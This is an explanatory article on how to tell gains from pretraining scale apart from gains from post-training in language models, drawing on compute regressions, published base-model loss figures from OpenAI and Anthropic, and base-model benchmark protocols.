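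Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would give a compute-equivalent gain of only about 2.2 times. Reasoning for 30 times as long would give a gain of nearly 10 times, close to Epoch AI's central estimate for the whole step to reasoning models. The two analyses therefore give roughly the same total but divide it differently.

Reinforcement learning still improved models for little extra compute at first, because developers began with so little of it. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase raises total training compute only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord expected leading companies to reach that point soon and thought the gains from little extra compute were nearly over. SemiAnalysis estimated that post-training would take more than half of Anthropic's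 and OpenAI's combined compute by late 2026, which suggests that the companies kept increasing it anyway. Ord's slopes also come from two early models on one kind of test, and a better training method could change them.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, objects to counting every longer answer as inference scaling, because harder tasks take more work for people as well as for models. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* reserves the term for gains that come from spending more relative to what a person would cost for the same task. If a new model does better at the same fraction of human cost, it has improved in some other way, even if it writes more tokens. A comment on Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* proposes checking whether the cost of inference doubles faster than the length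 of the tasks that models can complete.

That dispute is mainly about what future progress will cost. The source of the gain matters less when comparing pretraining scale, because a larger model without reasoning training lacks both parts of the gain. Letting that model write 30 times as much would not make up the difference, since, as Ord notes, models learn to use long reasoning productively through that training.

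### Regressions across released models

Where outsiders have only the scores of finished models, they can pool many of them and estimate statistically how much of the variation goes with compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, examined 77 base models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models of different sizes from one developer's recipe, such as Llama 2. They condensed the models' benchmark scores into a few measures of capability, the first of which accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation. Within a family, capability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

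$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f$$

Here *S* is the capability of model *m* and *C* is its training compute. Each model family *f* has its own slope θ and intercept ν, and the line fits well within each family (*R*² above 0.9). Two models from different families may therefore differ in capability because of their compute, because they lie on different lines, or both. Ruan and colleagues used only base models for this analysis, to avoid the complications of instruction tuning. Post-training adds further differences between finished models.

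Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to account for such differences with the release date and the developer. They studied 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 and fitted

$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

where *y* is the model's MMLU-Pro score, corrected for guessing, and *c* is its training compute. The term δ is the effect of the release period, ν is the effect of the developer, and ε is whatever remains. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the left-hand side, enough to move a score from 50 to about 69 percent.

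The other terms convert into compute the same way as the invented recipe. The effect of the latest period is 0.69, and 10 to the power 0.69/0.79 is about 7.5. A model released in that period therefore needed about 7.5 times less compute than one from the first period to get the same score. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft used it about 60 times as efficiently.

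After adjusting for compute and date, Mertens and colleagues found that models still varied widely in how efficiently they turned compute into score, even when they came from the same developer. A model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th, and 186 times as efficient on the hardest MATH problems. Post-training is one possible cause, as are specialization and other training choices. Still, a spread that wide could easily hide a tenfold difference in compute between two released models.

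Over longer periods, scale matters more than recipe because compute varies even more than recipes do. Training compute for the top-scoring model grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, and Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to compute. Claims of a plateau usually rest on one or two steps between neighboring models, where differences in recipe can affect performance as much as scale does.

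The regression can't show whether a particular large model got poor post-training. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best models of the first and last periods, the left-hand side of the equation rose by 2.5. The compute term predicted a rise of 2.9, and the date and developer terms another 1.0. The unexplained part fell by 1.3, so GPT-4.5 did worse relative to its compute, date and developer than Llama 2 did. That could mean weak post-training or smaller returns to scale.

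The compute figure could also be wrong. Mertens and colleagues had to rely on a website's estimates for the large closed models, and they acknowledge substantial uncertainty. They list GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the true figure were a tenth of that, the predicted score would drop by 0.79 on the same scale, eliminating more than half of the shortfall. They repeated the analysis without these estimates and still found that scaling was the main driver, but that version excludes the models that most plateau claims are about.

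Their separate regressions for major developers are similarly ambiguous. Ten times the compute added 1.10 among models with below-median compute and only 0.47 among those above the median. The smaller gain could reflect a plateau, but weaker post-training of the largest models would also flatten the line, as would random errors in the compute estimates.

Release dates are an imperfect substitute for post-training recipes. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better post-training, so the two effects are hard to separate. The date term is also an average for the whole field. If a developer releases a very large model with a year-old recipe, the regression assigns it the typical recipe of its release period, and the shortfall appears as an unexplained residual or a smaller benefit from compute. Mertens and colleagues obtained similar overall results with quarterly periods and with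 smooth time trends, but neither method measures the age of a particular model's recipe.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. At those rates, a model developed seven to ten months later would need only a tenth of the compute to reach the same capability. The estimate includes improvements in pretraining as well as post-training, and it follows only the most efficient models at each capability level, so it doesn't measure typical training recipes. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong called it an overestimate, partly because later models are more likely to have been developed with the benchmarks in mind and to have had reasoning training. Another participant questioned the point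 about reasoning training, but suggested that it might matter if such models substitute inference-time compute for training compute. Mertens and colleagues, who excluded reasoning models and averaged over all the others, found a factor of only 7.5 over roughly a year and a half.

A regression would ideally include post-training effort as a separate variable, but developers seldom publish it. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, one can't tell from a reasoning model's good benchmark scores how much compute its reasoning training took. It's also unclear what to count, because supervised fine-tuning can produce much of the improvement that people usually credit to reinforcement learning.

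## Comparing base models by how well they predict text

Regressions on released models rely on guesses about post-training, because they use only models that have already been post-trained. A developer can avoid this guesswork by measuring its base models before post-training starts. The usual measure is log-perplexity.

A researcher chooses text that none of the models trained on, such as private documents or pages written after the newest model's training data was collected. The researcher then runs each base model over the text and records the probability it gave to the actual next token at every position. The average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities is the model's loss. The models generate no text during the test, so the researcher doesn't have to word prompts, grade answers or set reasoning effort. Every model should get the same amount of preceding text, since more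 context makes the next token easier to predict.

Loss can be measured on the two bases before either has received a recipe, so comparing them this way doesn't require the score missing from the invented example, that of the large base with the new recipe. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. He writes that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

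However, the result is in nats per token, so it can show that the large base model is better than the small one, but not whether the large one would have scored 66 or 73 on the test with the new recipe.

### OpenAI's thirteen base models

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. He was proposing that AI companies agree on limits, based partly on loss, and cross each one only after reaching a milestone in monitoring their models. The test text was a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, which Hindustan Times describes as held out from training. OpenAI chose it because the company relies most on these losses to judge its pretraining.

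Pachocki's essay gives approximate values for a few models. Kaplan's reply of 4 December gives more exact ones, listing OpenAI's losses alongside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, includes both the losses and the scores, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives matching figures for GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5. The perplexities below are *e* raised to the power of the loss.

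| Model | Log-perplexity of the base | Perplexity | Capability score of the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | not given |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | not given |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 | not given |

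The table omits two models that matter for the argument, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* interprets OpenAI's chart as showing that GPT-5.2 predicts text about as well as GPT-4, which was released almost three years earlier, and GPT-5.5 about as well as GPT-4.5.

One other company, Microsoft, has a result on the same test. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, reported with OpenAI's permission that MAI-2 Base has a log-perplexity of 0.819. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes him as saying that this is in the same range as the base of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two numbers are directly comparable because Microsoft used OpenAI's tokenizer and test text.

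METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models by release date, leaving out the unreleased model. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 reports METR's uncertainty range for this ratio as roughly four to ten times.

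The early line also averages over a period of uneven progress. Going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered the loss by about 0.08, more than three years' worth of progress at the fitted rate, while going from GPT-4 to GPT-4o lowered it by less than 0.01. The thirteen models may also come from fewer than thirteen pretraining runs. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, which fits SemiAnalysis's report that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. The loss of o3 is only 0.002 lower, which could reflect a little more training on the same base model or a slightly different base model. So part of the flat stretch is probably one base model appearing several times under different names.

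### When better post-training hides slow pretraining

Between GPT-4o and o3, the capability score rose by 22 points while the base model's loss barely moved, so nearly all of the improvement must have come from post-training and the longer reasoning it made possible. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. According to 机器之心, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's own test text, but their capability scores are 130, 132.9 and 140.5, respectively.

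Here, better recipes made bases that had hardly changed look much better, which is the reverse of the error in the invented example, where a weak recipe made a better base look worse. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on its index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Someone who judged pretraining by the models released in 2025 could have taken the faster rate as proof that pretraining was still producing gains, and at OpenAI that would have been mostly wrong.

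The timing supports this reading. The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that the 2024 speed-up was specific to OpenAI, whose models then led the field for a while. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. The writer suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning gave both companies the same one-time boost, and that Anthropic's came later. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat when its models began improving faster, so better pretraining can't explain much of that change. Anthropic's case is less clear because its loss fell from 0.279 to 0.250 between February 2025 and April 2026, so better pretraining and reinforcement learning may both have contributed.

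A lower loss doesn't guarantee a better finished model either. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less. At Anthropic, an unreleased model from August 2026 has a loss of 0.238 and scores 175.8, while Opus 5.5 has a higher loss, 0.243, and scores 177.4. That gap is small, but ranking the two models by loss would still put the lower-scoring one first. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capability but no upper bound.

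All these scores come from Anthropic's version of the index. Anthropic ran its own models in their best internal configuration but ran OpenAI's models as the public gets them, so comparisons within one company are more reliable than comparisons between the two.

### Loss over time and loss against compute

Raschka takes OpenAI's chart as evidence that pretraining is not plateauing, but would like to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. This matters because a plateau claim, strictly speaking, is about how much loss falls as compute rises, and a chart of loss against date doesn't show how much compute each model used.

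If a company trains no larger models for two years, its loss will stay roughly flat even if scaling laws hold. OpenAI seems to have been in that position. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform*, in a comment on METR's analysis, that OpenAI is widely thought to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research paying off at once. Spud arrived close to the bend in METR's plot. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of research and then quickly did several larger runs with computing capacity it already had.

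gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but considers it the default explanation and thinks METR should have included it. It agrees with OpenAI's own statement that the acceleration came mostly from long-term research and investment in compute, with automation of research playing a smaller part. If it's right, the flat years tell us little about the returns to scale, since OpenAI was hardly testing them. The steep fall afterwards would be partly a matter of catching up and might not continue at the same rate.

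The steep part of the curve has its own ambiguity. Suppose that the exponent of 0.05 from the 2020 scaling-law paper applied to OpenAI's code and that the loss had no floor. Going from GPT-4o's 0.904 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 would then take

$$\left(\frac{0.904}{0.761}\right)^{1/0.05} \approx 31$$

times the compute. OpenAI could have reached that loss with 31 times as many FLOP and unchanged methods, or with five times as many FLOP and methods about six times as efficient. The exponent comes from older models and different text, so the 31 is only an illustration, but the same ambiguity would remain with any exponent. Better data and better algorithms lower the loss just as more compute does.

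Evidence from Anthropic suggests that methods can account for a large part of such a fall. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, in many cases far less. According to 机器之心, Kaplan explained that algorithmic progress has been so fast that total training compute now reflects a model's ability much less well than loss does. McCandlish also said that outsiders tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. This is a problem for the regressions too, because they rely on outside estimates of compute for many closed models.

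The fall in OpenAI's loss during 2026 is therefore good evidence that pretraining improved, but weaker evidence that increasing pretraining scale still helps. Plotting loss against training FLOP would help, but it would still mix the effects of scale and better methods unless the models shared the same data and algorithms. Scaling-law experiments avoid this by training a series of models that differ only in size and compute. Companies do run such experiments, but OpenAI's published points are for its successive main models, which each reflect several changes at once.

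### Tokenizers and bits per byte

Loss per token also depends on how long the tokens are. Suppose two models read a 1,000-byte file. The first model's tokenizer splits it into 300 tokens, and the model's average loss per token is 0.91. The second model's tokenizer splits it into 270 longer tokens, and the model's average loss per token is 0.95. The first model looks better by 0.04.

But the second model makes fewer predictions, and each one covers more text. Bits per byte takes account of this:

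$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{T \times L}{B \ln 2}$$

where *T* is the number of tokens, *L* the average loss per token and *B* the number of bytes, and dividing by ln 2 converts nats to bits. The first model gets 300 × 0.91 / (1,000 × 0.693), or 0.394. The second gets 270 × 0.95 / (1,000 × 0.693), or 0.370. So the second model predicts the file better, by about 6 percent, although its loss per token is higher. A compression program that used the models' probabilities could shrink the file to about 49 bytes with the first model and 46 with the second, which is the sense in which OpenAI calls its base models compressors.

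This matters for OpenAI's own series because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer, while GPT-4o used the newer o200k. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for the change. If the newer tokenizer cut OpenAI's code into, say, 5 percent fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.859 per old token. The improvement over GPT-4 would then be about 0.05 instead of 0.006, which would mean pretraining had progressed noticeably between the two models. The correction would not affect the comparison of GPT-4o with o1 and o3 if all three share a tokenizer, so the 22-point rise on a nearly unchanged base would stand.

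Suleyman suggests that companies may need to report bits per byte in future, because Microsoft's access to another company's tokenizer and test set is a special case. Even with the same units, models can only be compared if they are tested on the same text. Anthropic's losses, from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.225 for its latest internal model, are far below OpenAI's, but this doesn't mean that Claude 1 predicted text better than GPT-6.2 Astra. Faisal reports that the two companies measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider this a minor obstacle and expect that a reasonable third party could build a shared test set fairly easily.

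### Could the fall of 2026 be an artifact?

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* calls Toby Ord's suggestion that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact doubtful but possible. It also notes that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out data is small.

A small test set causes random error. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 2 nats and the test has 100,000 tokens, the standard error of the average is 2 divided by the square root of 100,000, or about 0.006 nats. The true error could be somewhat higher, because neighboring tokens in a program are not independent, or lower, because all the models are tested on the same text and have high loss on many of the same passages. Either way, random error could obscure the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which is also about 0.006 nats, but it could hardly produce the drop from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, which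 is more than 20 times larger.

A bigger worry is that the test contains only code, all of it from OpenAI. Developers adjust how much code they include in pretraining data, which Raschka gives as an example of the unglamorous work that still improves pretraining. If OpenAI raised the share of code in 2026, its models would predict code better without improving as much at everything else. Newer models may also have trained on more code that resembles OpenAI's, for instance because programmers everywhere had begun to use the same AI tools. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that GPT-2 and GPT-3's loss on code is a poor guide to their general abilities, given what they trained on. A milder version of this problem could affect comparisons between any two models in the series that trained on different mixtures of data.

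Microsoft's MAI-2 Base had a loss of 0.819, far below GPT-4o's, and Microsoft presumably didn't train it on OpenAI's private code. That makes it less likely that low losses come from the test text leaking into OpenAI's training data, though Microsoft may also have trained on a lot of code.

Anthropic's curve, measured on different data, also bends downwards, but much less sharply. Its loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. It then fell by about 0.043 a year up to the internal model of November 2026. The rate roughly doubled, whereas METR found a sevenfold increase for OpenAI. April is a somewhat arbitrary turning point, and the last point is an unreleased model, of the kind that METR excluded. Still, loss fell faster in 2026 at both companies, on different test data, so the acceleration is probably real. Its size at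 OpenAI may be partly due to testing on code, or to the backlog that gw describes.

### Ways to change the loss without changing the model's ability

Since Pachocki proposed loss as the basis for a limit on AI development, much of the debate has been about cheating. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, give the extreme example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which a company could surely build. The model would give zero probability to any token containing a Z, so a single Z in the test text would make its average loss infinite, because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite. Auditors would notice this trick at once, but Larsen and colleagues expect that subtler ones exist.

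Kaplan lists some changes that could affect a model's measured loss and that a company might make without meaning to cheat. Near the end of pretraining, developers normally reduce the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the model, and this lowers the loss. A company could change how it reduces the learning rate, train the model partly on another objective, or let the style of the test text drift away from that of the training data. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks companies could do this without weakening the model they get after reinforcement learning. They would also lose no business, because customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss.

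The proposed remedy is for auditors to inspect the training code and data. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors could also give a suspicious model some extra training to bring out abilities its developer had hidden. But they admit that it may be unclear what counts as cheating when a company changes its training objective for ordinary reasons.

OpenAI had no such limit to evade when it trained the models in its chart, so deliberate inflation of the loss is not much of a concern there, but unintentional distortions are. A base model measured before its learning rate has come down will look worse than one measured after, and a model measured after mid-training on code may look better on a test of code. For a fair comparison, researchers need to measure every model at the same stage, but the stages are becoming harder to tell apart, and OpenAI acknowledges that new methods can blur the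 line between them. Kaplan warns that a cap on pretraining loss might lead companies to move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage. A loss measured before that stage would then miss part of the pretraining.

### What a given fall in loss is worth

Even an accurate loss has to be translated into ability, which is difficult because the lowest possible loss is unknown. The loss fell by 0.143 from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code is 0.4, this fall removed 28 percent of the avoidable loss, but if it is 0.6, the fall removed 47 percent. This doesn't trouble Larsen and colleagues, because they favor slowing AI development now whatever the lowest possible loss is. But it makes the returns to pretraining at different times hard to compare, since equal falls in loss may not be equally hard to achieve or equally useful.

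Results from finished models don't suggest that a given drop in loss produces a fixed gain in capability. According to 机器之心, METR noted that the loss of OpenAI's models began to fall several times faster in 2026 without a comparable acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index. Perhaps the fall in loss on code overstates the general improvement, or perhaps post-training was contributing less than it had when reasoning models were new. The index's scale is also arbitrary, so a constant yearly gain in points might hide faster progress.

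OpenAI argues that loss matters by linking particular values to new abilities. GPT-4, with a loss of about 0.91, could use step-by-step reasoning productively. Models below 0.8 brought large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and says groundbreaking results began once it moved to a model at about 0.76. It expects further new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know which.

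OpenAI's explanation of the mathematics results may well be accurate, but it has the same weakness as comparisons of released models, because OpenAI's post-training was changing over the same period and reinforcement learning works especially well in mathematics. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* raises a similar objection by asking how much of the correlation between loss and ability arises because everything improves over time. OpenAI could test its explanation by giving the base model at 0.76 and an older one at about 0.90 the same post-training, then comparing them on the same problems.

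## Testing base models on tasks before post-training

Log-perplexity measures how well a base model predicts text, but most people want to know which problems it can solve. Researchers can test this by giving the base model problems directly, which also keeps differences in post-training out of the comparison. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) defends this choice for a 64-run study of model architectures, partly because post-training would have added noise to already noisy results.

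Allen-Zhu's comparison of architectures includes a fairly clean test of pretraining scale. Llama-style models with 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters were each trained on a trillion tokens from the same collection. The base models scored 44.5, 53.2 and 60.6 percent on MMLU, an easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro. The largest used about six times as much pretraining compute as the smallest and scored 16 points higher. Post-training can't explain the gap because none of the models had been post-trained. Training the smallest model on two trillion tokens instead of one added only a point, although the batch size and learning rates also changed. So the benefit of extra compute may depend heavily on whether it goes into a larger model or more data.

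### Getting answers from a model that only continues text

A base model that receives a bare question may continue with another question, as if it were completing an exam paper. One remedy is to put a few questions with their answers in the prompt before the new question. The model picks up the format from these examples without any change to its parameters.

On a multiple-choice test, the model doesn't have to write anything. The tester places each option *a* after the question *q* and adds up the log-probabilities of the option's *m* tokens:

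$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln p(a_i \mid q, a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})$$

The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. In an invented example, a model completing "The largest planet is" gives "a" a probability of 0.30, "Jupiter" 0.20 and "Saturn" 0.05. If it wrote freely, it would most often begin with "a", but when the options are Jupiter and Saturn, Jupiter scores higher and the answer is correct. Longer options tend to get lower totals, so testers often divide each total by the option's length.

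A base model may also be able to solve a problem but manage it only occasionally. Testers can sample many answers and calculate pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* answers is correct. If *c* of *n* sampled answers to a problem are correct, the estimate for that problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If a model gets two of eight attempts right, its pass@1 is 25 percent and its pass@4, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds, is 79 percent. Pass@k works well for programming, where a wrong program rarely passes its tests by luck. On questions with four options, random guessing would get at least one of eight attempts right 90 percent of the time, so a high pass@8 on such questions means little. Researchers also use pass@k to debate whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable.

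### A test on which every base model scored zero

These methods are hard to apply to agent tasks, which require a model to use tools over many steps. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRACTBENCH*, tested 38 models on 33 such tasks. In one, the model receives three download links that expire after 10, 30 and 60 seconds, and each download takes 8 seconds, so it has to start with the link that expires first. In others, it must pass on a long signed web address without changing any characters. A program grades each attempt from the log of requests the model sent to a server.

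Every base model scored 0 percent, including Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, Mistral models from 3 to 14 billion, and the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, whose post-trained version scored 56.6. Wang and colleagues conclude that models acquire the tested skill in post-training and that pretraining scale alone doesn't produce it.

The zero scores are weaker evidence about the base models' abilities than they seem, because a model can only succeed by sending requests. A base model that can't operate the tools fails every task, whatever else it could do. Wang and colleagues also gave the models a system prompt describing the task, a format that suits models trained to follow instructions. Some post-trained models also scored zero. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 made valid tool calls but gave up after one or two failures, before any deadline or signature mattered.

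A test that is too hard for every model in a group can't reveal differences among them, which is called a floor effect. In one such case, the largest Qwen 2.5 base model had 48 times as many parameters as the smallest, and both scored zero. After post-training, the models with up to 32 billion parameters still scored zero, but the 72-billion-parameter model scored 23.2 percent. If the largest base model already had some advantage, the test could show it only after post-training.

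### Base models as software agents

A protocol better suited to base models can recover a good deal of their performance. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, ran six base models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The model has to find the fault and edit the code, and automated tests check the result.

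Qin and colleagues gave the base model a prompt that looked like the log of a programmer already at work, with no system prompt or chat format. The log repeated a cycle of reasoning, a command between XML tags, and the computer's output. The first three steps came from a post-trained model's attempt at the same problem, and the base model continued from there for up to 30 steps. Software ran each command it wrote and added the real output to the log. If the base model tried to submit before editing anything, or kept repeating a command, it got one short hint.

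The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with eight attempts at each. In the names, "A3B" means 3 billion active parameters.

| Base model | Average attempt | At least one of eight | All eight | Average attempt, second harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 7.1 | 23.0 | 0 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 7.4 | 24.2 | 0 | 4.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 16.0 | 41.4 | 0.8 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 21.9 | 46.6 | 3.2 | 33.0 |
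| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 34.2 | 56.2 | 13.4 | 39.2 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7 | 59.4 | 16.4 | 37.5 |

Base models can do agent work, though unreliably. The models rank in roughly the same order with both harnesses, but the top two swap places, and the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 gains 11 points from the switch. Some successes may come from memory, because the projects and their fixes are public and could have been in the pretraining data.

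The format matters even more than the harness. On a sample of 100 problems, the larger Qwen3.5 base solved 33 percent with the standard prompt but 4.3 percent when the whole log had to be in JSON, a strict data format. MiMo fell from 42 to 14.7 percent. Without the three opening steps, Qwen3.5 solved 24 percent and MiMo 28 percent, so MiMo's lead was four points instead of nine. The opening steps give the models some help, for example by showing which files are relevant. Qin and colleagues found that longer openings began to reveal parts of the solution.

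The table doesn't give a clean measure of pretraining scale. The larger Qwen3.5 base beats the smaller one by 12 points, but it has only a third as many active parameters, so its pretraining took less compute unless it used more than three times as many tokens.

Qin and colleagues also compared two of the base models with their post-trained versions. Qwen3.5 35B-A3B rose from 34.2 to 49.4 percent and MiMo from 37.7 to 74.0 percent. Qin and colleagues don't treat these differences as estimates of what post-training added, because the base models used the adapted prompt and the post-trained models used the harness's original set-up. It's safer to compare the two models with each other at each stage, since they shared a set-up each time. MiMo led by 3.5 points before post-training and by 24.6 points after it.

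The failures of the two base models suggest that MiMo's extra 21 points may have come from differences between the bases rather than a better recipe at MiMo's developer. On the 100-problem sample, MiMo produced no edit in a third of its attempts, often because it kept exploring the code. When it did produce one, the edit was correct 63 percent of the time, against 44 percent for Qwen. If post-training had only taught both models to finish the job, and they had kept those success rates, MiMo would have led by about 20 points. That estimate is rough, since the models may have left the harder problems unfinished, but it shows how two bases with similar scores can have quite different potential.

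As a check, Qin and colleagues gave four of the base models the same light fine-tuning on 70,000 examples. The models' ranking stayed the same, but the gaps from the base test narrowed because the two weakest models gained about 12 points each and the two strongest about 3.

### Flat base scores and rising fine-tuned scores

Because results depend so much on the protocol, a tester could try several and keep the best score. *No Second Run* (2026), a report by SII and Xinxu AI on pretraining the model 801-30B-A3B, tracks the model's progress this way. The team tested each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) with probability scoring, worked examples and plain questions, and kept the highest score for each benchmark. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the highest-scoring protocol changed during training, so any single protocol would have underestimated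 some checkpoints.

Taking the maximum makes sense if the aim is to measure a model's best performance, but it also favors lucky results. If three protocols are equally good and each has an independent random error of about 2 points, the best of the three scores will be about 1.7 points too high on average. This does little harm if every model gets the same protocols, but a model tested in more ways than the others has an unfair advantage. When the team compared base models from different companies, it took the best of several set-ups only for Gemma 4, because that model was especially sensitive to the prompt, and Gemma 4 still came last.

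*No Second Run* also shows why a good base score isn't enough. The team briefly fine-tuned 23 checkpoints on the same supervised data, with two passes for early checkpoints and one for later ones, and compared scores before and after. Between 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens of pretraining, the average base score stayed near 61, but the average score after fine-tuning rose from 65.3 to 66.8. Between 8.1 and 11.5 trillion tokens, base scores again changed little, while fine-tuned scores rose by 2.4 points. Someone judging by base scores alone might have stopped pretraining too early.

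The ranking also changed after fine-tuning. Among the 13 earlier checkpoints, the one that ranked first as a base model came third, and the one that ranked sixth came first. The rank correlation between base and fine-tuned scores, which would be 1 if the order were identical, was 0.80 for this group and 0.44 for the 10 later checkpoints.

The swap at the top is weak evidence by itself. The two checkpoints were about 0.6 points apart both before and after fine-tuning, and the team fine-tuned each one only once, so chance could account for much of the change. The base and fine-tuned averages also come from different sets of benchmarks. The base benchmarks may have become insensitive to further improvement, in which case harder ones might have shown it without fine-tuning. The upward trends are more convincing because they extend over several checkpoints.

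Qin and colleagues saw something similar in their own model without fine-tuning it. In the last third of its first pretraining stage, the average on conventional base benchmarks rose by 0.25 points, while the share of software problems solved rose by 2.2 points. Flat scores on one set of base tests may therefore mean only that those tests can't detect what the model is still learning.

Larger differences between base models seem more likely to persist after fine-tuning. Qwen3.5 35B-A3B led 801-30B-A3B by 3.5 points as a base model and by 2.4 points after both received the same fine-tuning, though the two comparisons used different sets of 13 benchmarks. But on five other tests of factual knowledge, long documents and learning from context, the fine-tuned 801 model led by 8 points, so which model ranks higher depends on the tests.

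### Predicting the score after post-training

A purpose-built test might predict how well a model will perform after post-training better than ordinary base-model tests do. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes one called RuDE, based on the idea that a model may recognize a good answer before it can write one.

Each item has a request, a checklist for judging responses and two responses of similar length. One response meets every requirement, while the other is written to break some of them, for instance by leaving out a safety warning. Gemini 3 Pro writes both, and GPT-4.1 checks them against the list. The base model is given two worked examples, then both responses in random order, and gets the item right if it assigns the better response the higher probability. The 28,683 items cover medicine, law and finance, complex instructions,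 and creative writing. People who reviewed a sample of 100 items agreed with the automatic labels 92 percent of the time.

Li and colleagues tested 16 base models with RuDE and compared the results with how each model's instruction-tuned version scored on matching benchmarks. The correlations were above 0.90, whereas scores on conventional knowledge tests such as MMLU correlated only weakly with performance after instruction tuning. RuDE scores also rose with size within a family. The Gemma 3 base models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters scored 45.4, 58.1 and 61.8 percent. Newer pretraining could outweigh size, though, since the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model scored 53.5 percent and the older Qwen2.5 base model with 7 billion parameters scored 41.4 percent.

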